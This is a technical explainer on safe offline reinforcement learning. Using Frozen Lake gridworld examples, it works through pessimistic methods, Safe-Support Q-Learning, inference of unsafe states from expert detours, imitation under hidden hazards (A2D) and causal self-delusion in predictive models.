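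*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the best theoretical reason to expect such methods to stay out of unseen cells. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem in which the policy may use only state-action pairs that appear in the data. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states, even if the reward labels are wrong.

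Li and colleagues use a gridworld with a key worth 1 and lava worth −1. A recorded run ends as soon as it touches lava, while the others continue. The researchers replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Pessimistic value iteration still reached the key in all three cases, but cloning failed. Because the runs that hit lava were cut short, value iteration treated their missing remainder as the worst possible outcome.

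The effect was weaker for IQL and CQL, two popular methods. On two simulated walking tasks, their policies often stayed upright only about as long as the behaviour policy, while policies from two algorithms proven to be pessimistic stayed upright longer, whatever the reward labels. The theorem's conditions also exclude the slippery lake, where no policy that tries to cross is guaranteed to stay within fall-free data.

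Pessimism also needs tuning. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, ran pessimistic value iteration on a version of Gym Frozen Lake that penalises holes, using runs by an agent that moved at random. The policy approached the optimal one as the data grew, but slowly, because a random agent rarely gets past the holes to the goal. They chose the strength of the pessimism by hand to suit that lake. A designer with only recorded runs couldn't tune it this way, because that requires knowing how well each candidate policy performs.

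### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Lim and colleagues designed Safe-Support Q-Learning for training on safe runs. Their method begins with a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that is meant to stay in safe states. A programmer can write this policy by hand, derive it from an existing controller, or train it by cloning a dataset of safe runs. It doesn't need to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to compare different routes.

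The method then mixes in a small amount of random choice:

$$\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The agent never acts on this smoothed policy during training. It serves only in the calculations, where an action with probability zero would make the penalty below infinite.

The learning target replaces the plain maximum with a compromise between high value and staying close to $\tilde\pi_b$:

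$$y = r + \gamma \max_\pi \Big\{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\,Q(s',a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s') \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s')}{\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')}\Big\}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lim and colleagues solve the maximisation exactly, which gives

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_a \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}.$$

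If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is just $r$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary maximum. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the average Q-value under $\tilde\pi_b$. After training, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a' \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

This resembles IQL's weighted cloning, with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, except that smoothing gives untried actions some probability too.

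Lim and colleagues prove that these equations have a single solution for the Q-values. That solution includes a value for every action in every state, but training on safe runs never updates the values of the unsafe actions. The learned Q-values and the resulting policy therefore still depend on the initial values of those actions.

Safe-Support Q-Learning was compared with standard Q-learning on the 16 cells of Gym Frozen Lake, using the same behaviour policy for both and five random seeds. Both methods learned policies that reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy, but Safe-Support Q-Learning converged faster and varied less between seeds. The values of actions that led into holes stayed at zero under both methods, because neither was trained on any such action.

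The experiment therefore doesn't show that the new target keeps the agent out of holes. Standard Q-learning also left those actions at zero, and Lim and colleagues report success rates on this lake, not fall rates. They don't say whether slipping was on, or which values of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ they used. Their hand-written behaviour policy gives zero probability to actions that lead to holes, which suggests that slipping was off, since every route across the slippery lake risks a fall.

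Lim and colleagues also say that standard Q-learning overestimated values near the holes. This would be surprising on non-slippery ice, because with these rewards and estimates that start at zero, Q-learning can't estimate a recorded move's value above its true optimum. The fairly uniform values they observed could come from a discount factor close to 1.

Lim and colleagues' other task was CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step. They counted any tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. When the agent could only push left or right, the method reached the best possible score, even with a behaviour policy learned from data. When the agent could also choose how hard to push, the method learned steadily if the behaviour policy came from a hand-designed controller. If the behaviour policy was learned from data, scores were low and value estimates were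 inaccurate, which they attribute to errors in the learned policy. The pole appeared to stay at safe angles, but the agent was too conservative to do the task well, while some other methods benefited from extrapolating beyond the data.

### When zero is a high value

Neither Gym Frozen Lake nor CartPole gives negative rewards, which favours this method. Zero is the lowest possible return in both, so an untried action with an initial value of zero looks bad. Many gridworlds give −1 for each step to encourage short routes, and there zero is better than any real return. Lim and colleagues did not test this case, so the figures below are a new calculation from their formulas.

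This example uses the six-move expert route on calm ice, with a reward of −1 per step, no discounting, $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.04$. In each cell on the route, the one recorded action has a smoothed probability of 0.97 and the three untried actions have 0.01 each. All Q-values start at zero.

At (4,3), one step from the goal, the recorded action has a Q-value of −1. Its weight in the policy is $0.97 \times e^{-1} = 0.357$, and the untried actions together have a weight of $0.03 \times e^0 = 0.03$. The agent takes the recorded action with probability $0.357/0.387$, or 92 percent. At (3,3), the recorded action's Q-value is $-1 + \ln 0.387 = -1.95$. Repeating the calculation back to the start gives:

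| Steps from the goal | Cell | Q-value of the recorded action | Chance of an untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,3) | −1.00 | 8% |
| 2 | (3,3) | −1.95 | 18% |
| 3 | (3,2) | −2.78 | 33% |
| 4 | (3,1) | −3.41 | 48% |
| 5 | (2,1) | −3.78 | 58% |
| 6 | (1,1) | −3.95 | 62% |

In cell (2,1), five steps from the goal, the agent is more likely to take an untried action than the recorded one. It steps into the hole on the cell's right on 19 percent of visits. It follows the expert's route without deviating only 4 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent under Gym Frozen Lake's own rewards and the same settings. The lake and the expert's moves are the same in both cases, and the six-move route is optimal under both reward schemes.

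A smaller $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, because the policy depends more on the Q-values. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent takes an untried action 99.9 percent of the time even at (4,3). If all Q-values start at −10 instead and $\lambda$ is back at 1, the chance of an untried action falls below 0.1 percent in every cell on the route.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in neural networks, whose estimates usually start near zero. Adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. A positive constant makes untried actions look worse, which helps offline learning, while a negative one encourages the agent to explore. This equivalence assumes a task that never ends. On a lake where the episode stops at the goal, adding a constant to each step's reward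 also changes how much the agent gains by reaching the goal early, so changing the initial Q-values directly is safer.

### Unfamiliar cells that are safe

With suitable starting values or a strong enough penalty, these methods keep an agent close to recorded behaviour, but they treat all unrecorded actions alike. In the constrained problem that Li and colleagues describe, a step into a hole counts as no worse than a step onto solid ice if neither is in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

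Suppose an expert starts at (1,4), in the top right corner of the calm lake. Holes at (2,4) and (3,4) block the way straight down, so the expert goes around them through (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3), which takes five moves. If the holes then freeze over, the direct route takes three moves, but a learner trained on the old runs with any of these methods will keep going around.

Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalizing unfamiliar actions gives little help once the agent has reached an unfamiliar state. Their method adds a preference for actions that lead to states common in the data. This could bring an agent that has strayed from the expert's route back to it, though familiar cells can also be dangerous. The method averaged 89.0 across 15 datasets from simulated robots, compared with 86.2 for the next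 best method, but these scores measure reward, not accidents.

Jiang and colleagues describe the well-recorded regions as "safe", which is reasonable if the behaviour policy avoided hazards. But on the slippery lake, the policy that follows the shortest calm-ice route almost always falls into a hole, so holes are among the most frequently recorded cells in its data.

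## Can unsafe cells be inferred from the routes experts decline?

The expert who starts at (1,4) on the calm lake takes five moves to go around column 4, although going straight down would take three. If (2,4) and (3,4) were both solid ice, an expert who wanted to arrive quickly would have gone straight down. A learner that knows the expert wants to arrive quickly can therefore conclude that at least one of those cells is unsafe, even though no recorded run enters either.

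Researchers call this constraint inference. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an early version for robots. Their algorithm generates paths that score better on the task's objective than the recorded ones, and assumes that each is unsafe somewhere. This doesn't identify which cell on the path is unsafe. Real experts also sometimes take a longer route for no good reason, so it helps to put the argument in terms of probability.

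### How strong is the evidence from a detour?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert usually takes good routes and occasionally takes worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, an allowed trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')}.$$

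With a larger $\beta$, the expert sticks more closely to the best routes. Forbidding a cell removes every trajectory through it from $Z(C)$, which makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The maximum-likelihood constraint removes the most probability possible without removing a recorded run.

Suppose the expert at (1,4) receives a reward of −1 for each move, $\beta$ is 1, and the expert considers only routes of at most five moves that never revisit a cell. If column 4 is clear, seven such routes lead to the goal: the direct one and six that take five moves.

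| Unsafe cells | Routes available | Probability of the recorded route |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 7 | 7.5% |
| (2,4) only | 2 | 50% |
| (3,4) only | 2 | 50% |
| both | 1 | 100% |

One run favours "both" over "neither" by 13 to 1, but over either cell alone by only 2 to 1. After ten identical runs, the odds for "both" over one cell alone are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

If an unconstrained expert would cross a cell in a share $p$ of its runs, forbidding the cell multiplies $Z$ by $1-p$. A set of $N$ runs that all avoid the cell therefore favours "unsafe" over "safe" by a factor of $(1-p)^{-N}$. For a cell that the expert would cross in 30 percent of runs, ten such runs give $0.7^{-10}$, or about 35 to 1. For a cell that it would cross in 1 percent of runs, ten runs give about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence, and reaching 35 to 1 would take about 355 runs.

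These factors multiply the learner's starting odds that a cell is a hole. If the starting probability is one in ten, a factor of 35 raises the odds to about 4 to 1. Cells off the expert's natural route stay close to their starting odds, so their safety remains uncertain.

### Choosing which cells to forbid

Taken literally, the maximum-likelihood rule forbids every state and action missing from the data, because each extra ban can only make the recorded runs more probable. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one ban at a time. Their algorithm picks the ban that removes the most remaining probability, recalculates, and stops when another ban would bring the predicted runs only slightly closer to the recorded ones.

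The test used a 9×9 grid where the agent can also move diagonally and its goal is to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 runs, the algorithm recovered several of the true constraints, which included forbidden cells and actions. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than ten runs and a lenient stopping rule, many of the bans it inferred were false.

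Scobee and Sastry also divided a floor into cells one foot wide and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They first learned the walkers' preferences from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle, although it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three clear cells as forbidden. Missing those obstacle cells had little effect on predictions of where people would walk, because the bans it did find already made people unlikely to enter them.

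*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) describes methods that report uncertainty instead of a single set of unsafe cells. A Bayesian method estimates the probability of each possible set. Another method returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence level the designer chooses. It can also indicate when to stop collecting expert runs.

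### What the learner must already know

To calculate $p$, the learner needs to know where each action leads, what reward the expert is seeking, and how reliably the expert seeks it. The answer can depend heavily on this reliability, $\beta$. In the example at (1,4), one run favours "both" over "neither" by 7 to 1 if $\beta$ is 0.1, which describes an expert who moves almost at random, and by 409 to 1 if $\beta$ is 3.

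The formula also assumes that the expert makes a fresh random choice in each run. An expert who always breaks ties the same way gives much weaker evidence. On the solid lake, where (3,4) is ice, two of the five shortest routes from (1,1) cross (3,4). If the expert picked among the five at random, ten runs that avoided (3,4) would favour a hole there by $0.6^{-10}$, or 165 to 1. But the expert in that example made the same six moves on either lake, so its runs can't show whether (3,4) is a hole. The same calculation also gives 165 to 1 that (1,2) is unsafe, although it is ice on both lakes.

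Slippery ice adds another difficulty, because the expert doesn't fully control which cells it enters. Liu and colleagues describe an extension that forbids an action when its chance of leading into an unsafe cell exceeds a threshold. Discarding every run with a fall also distorts the data, because an action that causes a fall one time in three loses a third of its recorded uses. Scobee and Sastry suggest adjusting the transition probabilities to account for this.

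Even a perfect expert's routes may not reveal exactly which cells are unsafe. If a patch of ice always carries the agent into a hole, a competent expert avoids both the patch and the hole. The patch is a doomed state, meaning that an agent there can no longer avoid an unsafe cell, even though the patch itself isn't unsafe. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference recovers the doomed states along with the unsafe ones. This larger set is useful for an agent that moves as the expert did, but it could be too strict for an agent with better grip, which might be able to cross the ice safely.

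### Does the expert dislike the cell, or is it forbidden?

The main objection to constraint inference is that an expert might take the same detour around a cell it merely dislikes as around one it is forbidden to enter. If each move has a reward of −1, the expert's two extra moves show only that something on the direct route, whether a fatal hole or a puddle, is worth at least two moves to avoid.

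Whether a learner infers a ban or a penalty matters when the task changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the expert always takes a route worth 9 over one worth 10. A learner can explain this by forbidding a cell on the better route, or by subtracting, say, 1.5 for entering it. Now suppose the expert's route is worth only 8. A learner with the ban still takes it, but a learner with the penalty goes through the cell, because $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$ is more than 8.

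*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) allows for constraints that the expert dislikes violating but doesn't treat as absolute. It gives each constraint its own penalty and uses Scobee and Sastry's grid for its tests. This is reasonable for puddles, but for a hole, the expert's runs give only a lower bound on the penalty. A longer detour around the hole raises that bound, but no detour can prove that the hole is forbidden at any penalty.

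Penalties have a further problem if the expert follows a cost limit. On the slippery lake, the best policy with a 5 percent limit on falls decides at random whether to attempt the careful crossing. This random choice is optimal under a reward function only if crossing and staying are equally good. A policy that always crosses is then also optimal, and it falls 18 percent of the time. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that in some tasks, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning (which infers rewards from behaviour) could return has an optimal policy that breaks the limit.

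In Zhou and Li's grid, a reward inferred from safe expert runs led to an unsafe policy. To fix this, they test each candidate policy with a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of entering an unsafe cell. If that probability exceeds the designer's limit, the program produces a set of the policy's unsafe trajectories whose combined probability also exceeds the limit. The learner then adjusts its reward to favour policies close to the expert's and far from those trajectories.

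With a limit of 5 percent, this produced a policy that entered an unsafe cell 4.2 percent of the time, much less often than the expert's policy. Stricter limits can make the agent worse at its task. When Zhou and Li applied the method to balancing a pole on a cart, a 5 percent limit cut the probability of breaking the safety rule from 49.1 percent to 0.04 percent, but the average balancing time fell from 165 steps to 83. The guarantee comes from a list of unsafe cells that the designer supplies and the algorithm doesn't infer.

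### Several tasks

One way to answer the objection is to observe experts doing different tasks in the same gridworld. If experts heading for ten different goals all avoid a cell, a ban that applies to everyone explains this better than ten separate dislikes. Different goals also put more cells on some expert's natural route, which raises $p$ for hazards and shows that other cells are safe.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this into a game. For $K$ tasks with known rewards $r^i$, they solve

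$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\; \max_{\lambda^i \ge 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ G_i(r^i) - \lambda^i\, G_i(c) \Big],$$

where $G_i(f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under the expert's policy for task $i$, minus its expected total under the learner's policy $\pi^i$. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the most rewarding policy for each task under the current constraint $c$, then changes $c$ to penalise whatever those policies do that the experts don't. All the tasks share $c$, but each has its own weight $\lambda^i$.

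Experts with different rewards may need separate weights. Suppose a second expert on the slippery lake earns 2 at the goal instead of 1, with the same 5 percent limit on falls. It behaves exactly like the first expert, but it is indifferent between crossing and staying when the penalty per fall is 28/3, compared with 14/3 for the first, so no single penalty explains both. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, even when the learner knows both rewards.

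Kim and colleagues tested their method on ten tasks in a maze, using a simulated four-legged robot. From one task alone, the learner inferred walls that weren't there, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterwards didn't work either. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the maze's layout. It practised in a simulator where the robot could pass through the walls, so this was not offline learning.

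Kim and colleagues' theorem for identifying a constraint completely requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 64 in Gym Frozen Lake, with its 16 cells and four moves. It also requires each expert to give up some reward because of the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and prove the weaker result that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learner will be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind. They also acknowledge that two constraints can't be told apart from expert runs if they differ only in states no expert visits, as with the hole lake and the solid lake.

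### Several experts with unknown goals

Lindner and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows the rewards. They start from a set of safe policies, which may come from experts with different goals, and allow the learner to use any mixture of them. If two policies each have an expected cost of at most $\xi$, a mixture that follows the first with probability $\alpha$ has an expected cost of

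$$\alpha J_c(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha) J_c(\pi_2) \le \xi,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost. The learner can then choose the best mixture for a new task without knowing what the cost is or why the experts avoided anything. In gridworlds and a driving simulator, this method learned safe behaviour, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often learned unsafe policies.

They also prove that for any policy outside the set of mixtures, there are rewards and constraints under which every expert behaved optimally but that policy is unsafe. So without information about the experts' goals, the learner has to treat cells that none of them visited as forbidden. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task.

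The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates of each expert's behaviour. If an expert falls in 10 percent of runs and somebody deletes those runs, the learner will wrongly count that expert's policy as safe.

### Terrain no expert has crossed

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, have the learner prepare for the worst where the evidence runs out. They describe each cell by its features, such as its type of terrain, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Many sets of weights $w$ may be consistent with the expert's behaviour, in the sense that the expert comes within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward. The learner then chooses

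$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w \cdot \Psi(\pi),$$

where $W$ is the set of consistent weights and $\Psi(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. This is called the maxmin policy, because it maximises the minimum reward.

Suppose the top route is worth 100 under one consistent set of weights and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The maxmin policy takes the bottom route even if the expert took the top one, because the bottom route's worst case is 90 and the top route's is 70.

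In the main experiment, an expert acted in a 10×10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner had to cross a 50×50 grid that also contained a fifth. The expert's behaviour put no useful limit on the fifth terrain's weight, so the learner assumed the terrain was bad and avoided it completely. A comparison policy that gave the fifth terrain a random weight often crossed it. When the agent's moves were partly random, the learner's maxmin policy kept further away from the unknown terrain.

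This is a form of pessimism about kinds of terrain instead of individual cells. The learner can cross thousands of cells that no expert visited if their terrain is familiar, which is an advantage over the offline methods that avoid every unrecorded action. The advantage depends on features that distinguish dangerous terrain from safe terrain. If weak ice and solid ice have the same features, the learner will treat them the same way.

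Data from a second expert can make the learner less cautious. In a version of the pole-balancing task, Huang and colleagues put a blue block on one side of the cart and a yellow block on the other. A learner with data from one expert, who had avoided the blue block and never encountered the yellow one, avoided both. After it also received data from an expert who moved freely past the yellow block, it learned that the yellow block was harmless.

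### Inferring constraints from fixed data

Most of the larger-scale work is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's method, and later work often replaces the list of forbidden cells with a neural network. Like Kim and colleagues' method, these methods usually alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint. Training the policy normally takes trial and error in the environment or a simulator, which an offline learner doesn't have. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' formulation to learn functions that a controller can use to keep a system in safe states.

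ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024, avoids new trials but needs a second dataset from policies that may break the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) remove that requirement in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their learner uses safe expert runs to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then takes a short stretch of an expert run, changes the actions slightly, and uses the model to predict the result. The learner treats the altered stretch as unsafe if its predicted reward, including the estimated value of the state where it ends, is higher than the original's.

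The justification is a more precise version of the argument about detours. Suppose the expert is optimal, the model is correct, and the value at the end of each stretch is the best that a safe policy could achieve from there. If an altered stretch were safe and earned more, the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the first assumption. So any altered stretch that earns more must break the constraint at some point.

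The actual method has only estimates of the environment and the values, both drawn from the expert's runs. On the calm lake, it would have to predict what happens after moving down from (1,4), a move the expert never made. It also raises the average danger score of the whole altered stretch, although the proof shows only that at least one step in it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues defend this by reporting that many states on such stretches were unsafe in their tests.

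In four simulated mazes, they divided the area shared by the inferred and true unsafe regions by the total area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which had additional data. For this comparison, every method marked the 15 percent of positions it rated most dangerous as unsafe, so the score reflects how well a method locates the hazards more than how well it estimates their size.

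A planner that used the inferred constraints to cross the mazes spent 4.2 to 9.3 percent of its time in unsafe areas, compared with 14.0 to 20.9 percent for ICSDICE. A planner with the true map still spent up to 6.0 percent of its time in unsafe areas, because the controller sometimes cut across corners. On five tasks with simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 34.6 to 96.8 percent relative to ICSDICE. On one of those tasks, a four-legged robot still broke the constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

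## What goes wrong when the expert saw a hazard that the learner cannot see?

Most constraint inference methods assume that unsafe cells stay in place and that the learner sees the same grid as the expert. In weak-ice Frozen Lake, the unsafe cell is a patch of weak ice that moves between episodes and that only the expert can see. A learner that imitates this expert as closely as possible can still walk onto the weak ice.

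### One patch of weak ice

The lake that Warrington and colleagues built has 25 cells, with the weak ice placed at random in one of the nine interior ones. Each move costs 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and stepping on the weak ice costs 100. Their reported rewards fit a lake without slipping, where the episode ends on the weak ice and the start and goal face each other across the middle row:

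| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ice | ice | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | ice | weak? | weak? | weak? | ice |
| Row 3 | start | weak? | weak? | weak? | goal |
| Row 4 | ice | weak? | weak? | weak? | ice |
| Row 5 | ice | ice | ice | ice | ice |

An expert who can see the patch walks straight along row 3 when that row is clear, which takes four moves and earns $20 - 8 = 12$. In three out of nine episodes, the patch lies in row 3 and the expert steps around it, which takes six moves and earns 8.

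A learner that can't see the patch does best by walking around the edge of the lake, which takes eight moves and earns 4 points. If it crosses directly, it hits the patch one time in three. The fall comes after one, two or three moves, so the learner loses 104 points on average when it falls.

| Policy | Calculation | Result | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who sees the patch | $\tfrac23 \times 12 + \tfrac13 \times 8$ | 10.67 | 10.66 |
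| Learner that imitates this expert | $\tfrac23 \times 12 + \tfrac13 \times (-104)$ | −26.67 | −26.6 |
| Best policy that can't see the patch | $20 - 8 \times 2$ | 4 | 4 |

Even without seeing the patch, the imitator could do far better. The penalty for weak ice is 100 points, and crossing directly would be the better choice only if it were less than 8.

Warrington and colleagues trained this imitator with DAgger, so it could query the expert throughout training. Querying the expert doesn't help here because its answers are good only for an agent that can see the ice.

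### Why the learner copies an average

Let $s$ be the full state, including the position of the patch, and let $b$ be what the learner knows, which on this lake is its own position. The learner has to choose a single set of action probabilities for all the states that look the same to it. Warrington and colleagues prove that the closest imitation of an expert $\pi_E$ is then

$$\hat\pi(a \mid b) = \sum_s P(s \mid b)\, \pi_E(a \mid s),$$

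the expert's policy averaged over everything the learner can't see.

Imitation minimises the average of $-\ln \pi(a \mid b)$ over the expert's actions. Since $\pi(a \mid b)$ doesn't depend on the hidden part of the state, this average depends only on how often the expert takes each action when the learner knows $b$, and it is smallest when $\pi(a \mid b)$ equals those frequencies. The same proof applies to behaviour cloning, with frequencies taken from the recorded runs.

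Suppose the expert keeps to row 3 and steps up into row 2 only when the weak ice is directly ahead. At the start, it goes up if the weak ice is at (3,2) and right for the other eight possible positions. The learner cannot see the ice, so its closest imitation goes right with probability 8/9 and up with probability 1/9, wherever the ice is.

If the learner always picks the most common action, it walks straight across. If it samples from the averages, it sometimes takes a detour, which also passes through at least three interior cells. Either way, it hits the patch at least a third of the time. More recorded runs would only make its estimate of the same average more accurate.

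The expert's runs also never follow the edge of the lake, which is the only route that is safe without seeing the patch. The expert can detour in six moves without entering row 1 or row 5, so the data contains no moves along the edge, and an offline method that keeps to recorded actions can't find that route.

Imitation is safe if the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly from what it sees, a condition that Warrington and colleagues call identifiability. Even a small mismatch can ruin the result. A learner that always goes right at the start matches the expert there in eight of nine episodes, but it falls during the crossing in three of the nine.

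### Retraining the expert

Warrington and colleagues address this problem by changing the expert. Their algorithm, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), trains the expert and learner policies together. It repeatedly collects runs from a mixture of the two policies, adjusts the expert so that a learner imitating it would earn more reward, and trains the learner to imitate the adjusted expert.

The expert's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

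$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(b,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

where the expectation covers the states the learner visits and the actions the expert would take there. The expert still sees the full state $s$, but $Q(b,a)$ is the value of the action to the learner, averaged over the possible positions of the patch. Crossing therefore has a low value even in episodes where the expert can see that row 3 is clear. The expert learns to walk around the edge every time, and the learner can copy that exactly.

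In the experiments, A2D reached the best possible reward for a learner that can't see the patch. It took about as many moves as ordinary reinforcement learning with a full view of the environment. Without an expert, reinforcement learning from images of the lake didn't reach that reward in the same number of moves, but it did when the agent received its position directly.

A2D can fail when it estimates $Q(b,a)$ from the rewards of individual runs, as the standard version does. Those rewards depend on the hazard's true position, so the expert can learn to rely on information the learner lacks. In one test, the expert had to choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger, and could reach the goal in a single move. It learned to go straight to the correct door and received a reward of 18, while the learner copying it received −42. Training a separate network to estimate $Q(b,a)$ fixed this.

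A2D can't be used with a fixed dataset, because it retrains the expert, and here the expert's runs are already recorded. It also needs data on what happens when the learner walks across the lake without seeing the patch, and collecting that data means the learner falls in during training. But a designer who has not yet recorded the expert's runs could apply the same idea by asking the expert to walk around the edge in every episode, which would make the runs safe to clone.

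### Why recorded rewards do not help

Offline reinforcement learning would use the recorded rewards that the imitator ignores, but on this lake those rewards make crossing look better than it is.

Every recorded run straight across earns 12, every detour earns 8, and no run includes the −100 penalty. Undiscounted Q-learning gives the last move of a crossing a value of 18 and the moves before it 16, 14 and 12. It therefore values "right" at 12 in the starting cell, although a learner that can't see the patch averages −26.7 by crossing. The estimated risk of crossing is zero because the dataset contains no failed crossings.

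Pessimism doesn't correct this, because it lowers the value of rare actions and "right" is the most common action in the data. Li and colleagues' guarantee that a sufficiently pessimistic learner stays among recorded safe states doesn't apply, because it assumes a Markov decision process. Here, the outcome of a step right also depends on a patch that isn't part of the learner's state.

Statisticians call the patch's position a confounder, because it affects both the expert's action and the outcome. The expert goes right when that is safe, so the recorded outcomes show how safe the move is when chosen by someone who knows where the patch is.

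This is harder to guard against than the case of the hole lake and the solid lake, where one unvisited cell might or might not have been a hole. A second lake of 25 cells could have no weak ice and an expert who steps aside at random, as often and in the same places as the first expert. The two experts would produce the same runs with the same probabilities and rewards, but a learner that can't see the patch should go around the edge on the first lake and straight across on the second. Avoiding unfamiliar cells kept the agent safe in the earlier case, but it doesn't help here because the dangerous cells are among those the expert visited.

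A learner that assumes the expert is competent can still treat the detours as a clue. The expert gives up 4 points in a third of the runs, so it probably knew something the learner doesn't. Ordinary constraint inference would miss this because it looks for cells that are always forbidden, and the expert crosses every cell in row 3 in most runs. The learner would have to consider that the hazard might move.

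It would also have to know how bad the hazard is. Suppose the patch were a puddle that the agent could walk through, losing $k$ points. An expert who sees the puddle detours whenever $k$ is more than 4. A learner that can't see it earns $12 - k/3$ on average by going straight across, so it should take the edge only if $k$ is more than 24. If $k$ is 10, the expert is right to detour, but the learner should still go straight across.

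### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model that predicts the outcomes of its own actions can make the same mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many such episodes without access to the expert's information.

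As a predictor, the model works well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens a box $a$, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

where $\theta$ is the box that contains the prize.

When the model chooses, it has no information, so it picks a box at random. It then uses the same formula to predict what is inside. The formula treats the choice as though the expert had made it, so the model assigns probability 1 to a prize in whichever box it picked, when the true probability is 1/2.

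The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The model's own choice provides no evidence about where the prize is, so $P(\theta)$ stays at 1/2 for each box:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac12.$$

On the lake, a model that conditions on its own step to the right assigns probability 1 to (3,2) being solid, because the expert would never have stepped there otherwise. If the model treats the step as an intervention, that probability is 8/9. The probability of success for the whole crossing is 1 under the first calculation and 2/3 under the second.

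Using the second formula requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the first formula would be right even for the model's own choices. The recorded episodes would look the same whichever caused the other, so the causal order has to come from outside the data.

They also explain how to train a model to treat its past actions as interventions. After the model acts, the expert, who knows the hidden facts, says what it would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's answer but continues from its own action. This method resembles DAgger and requires an expert who is available to answer.

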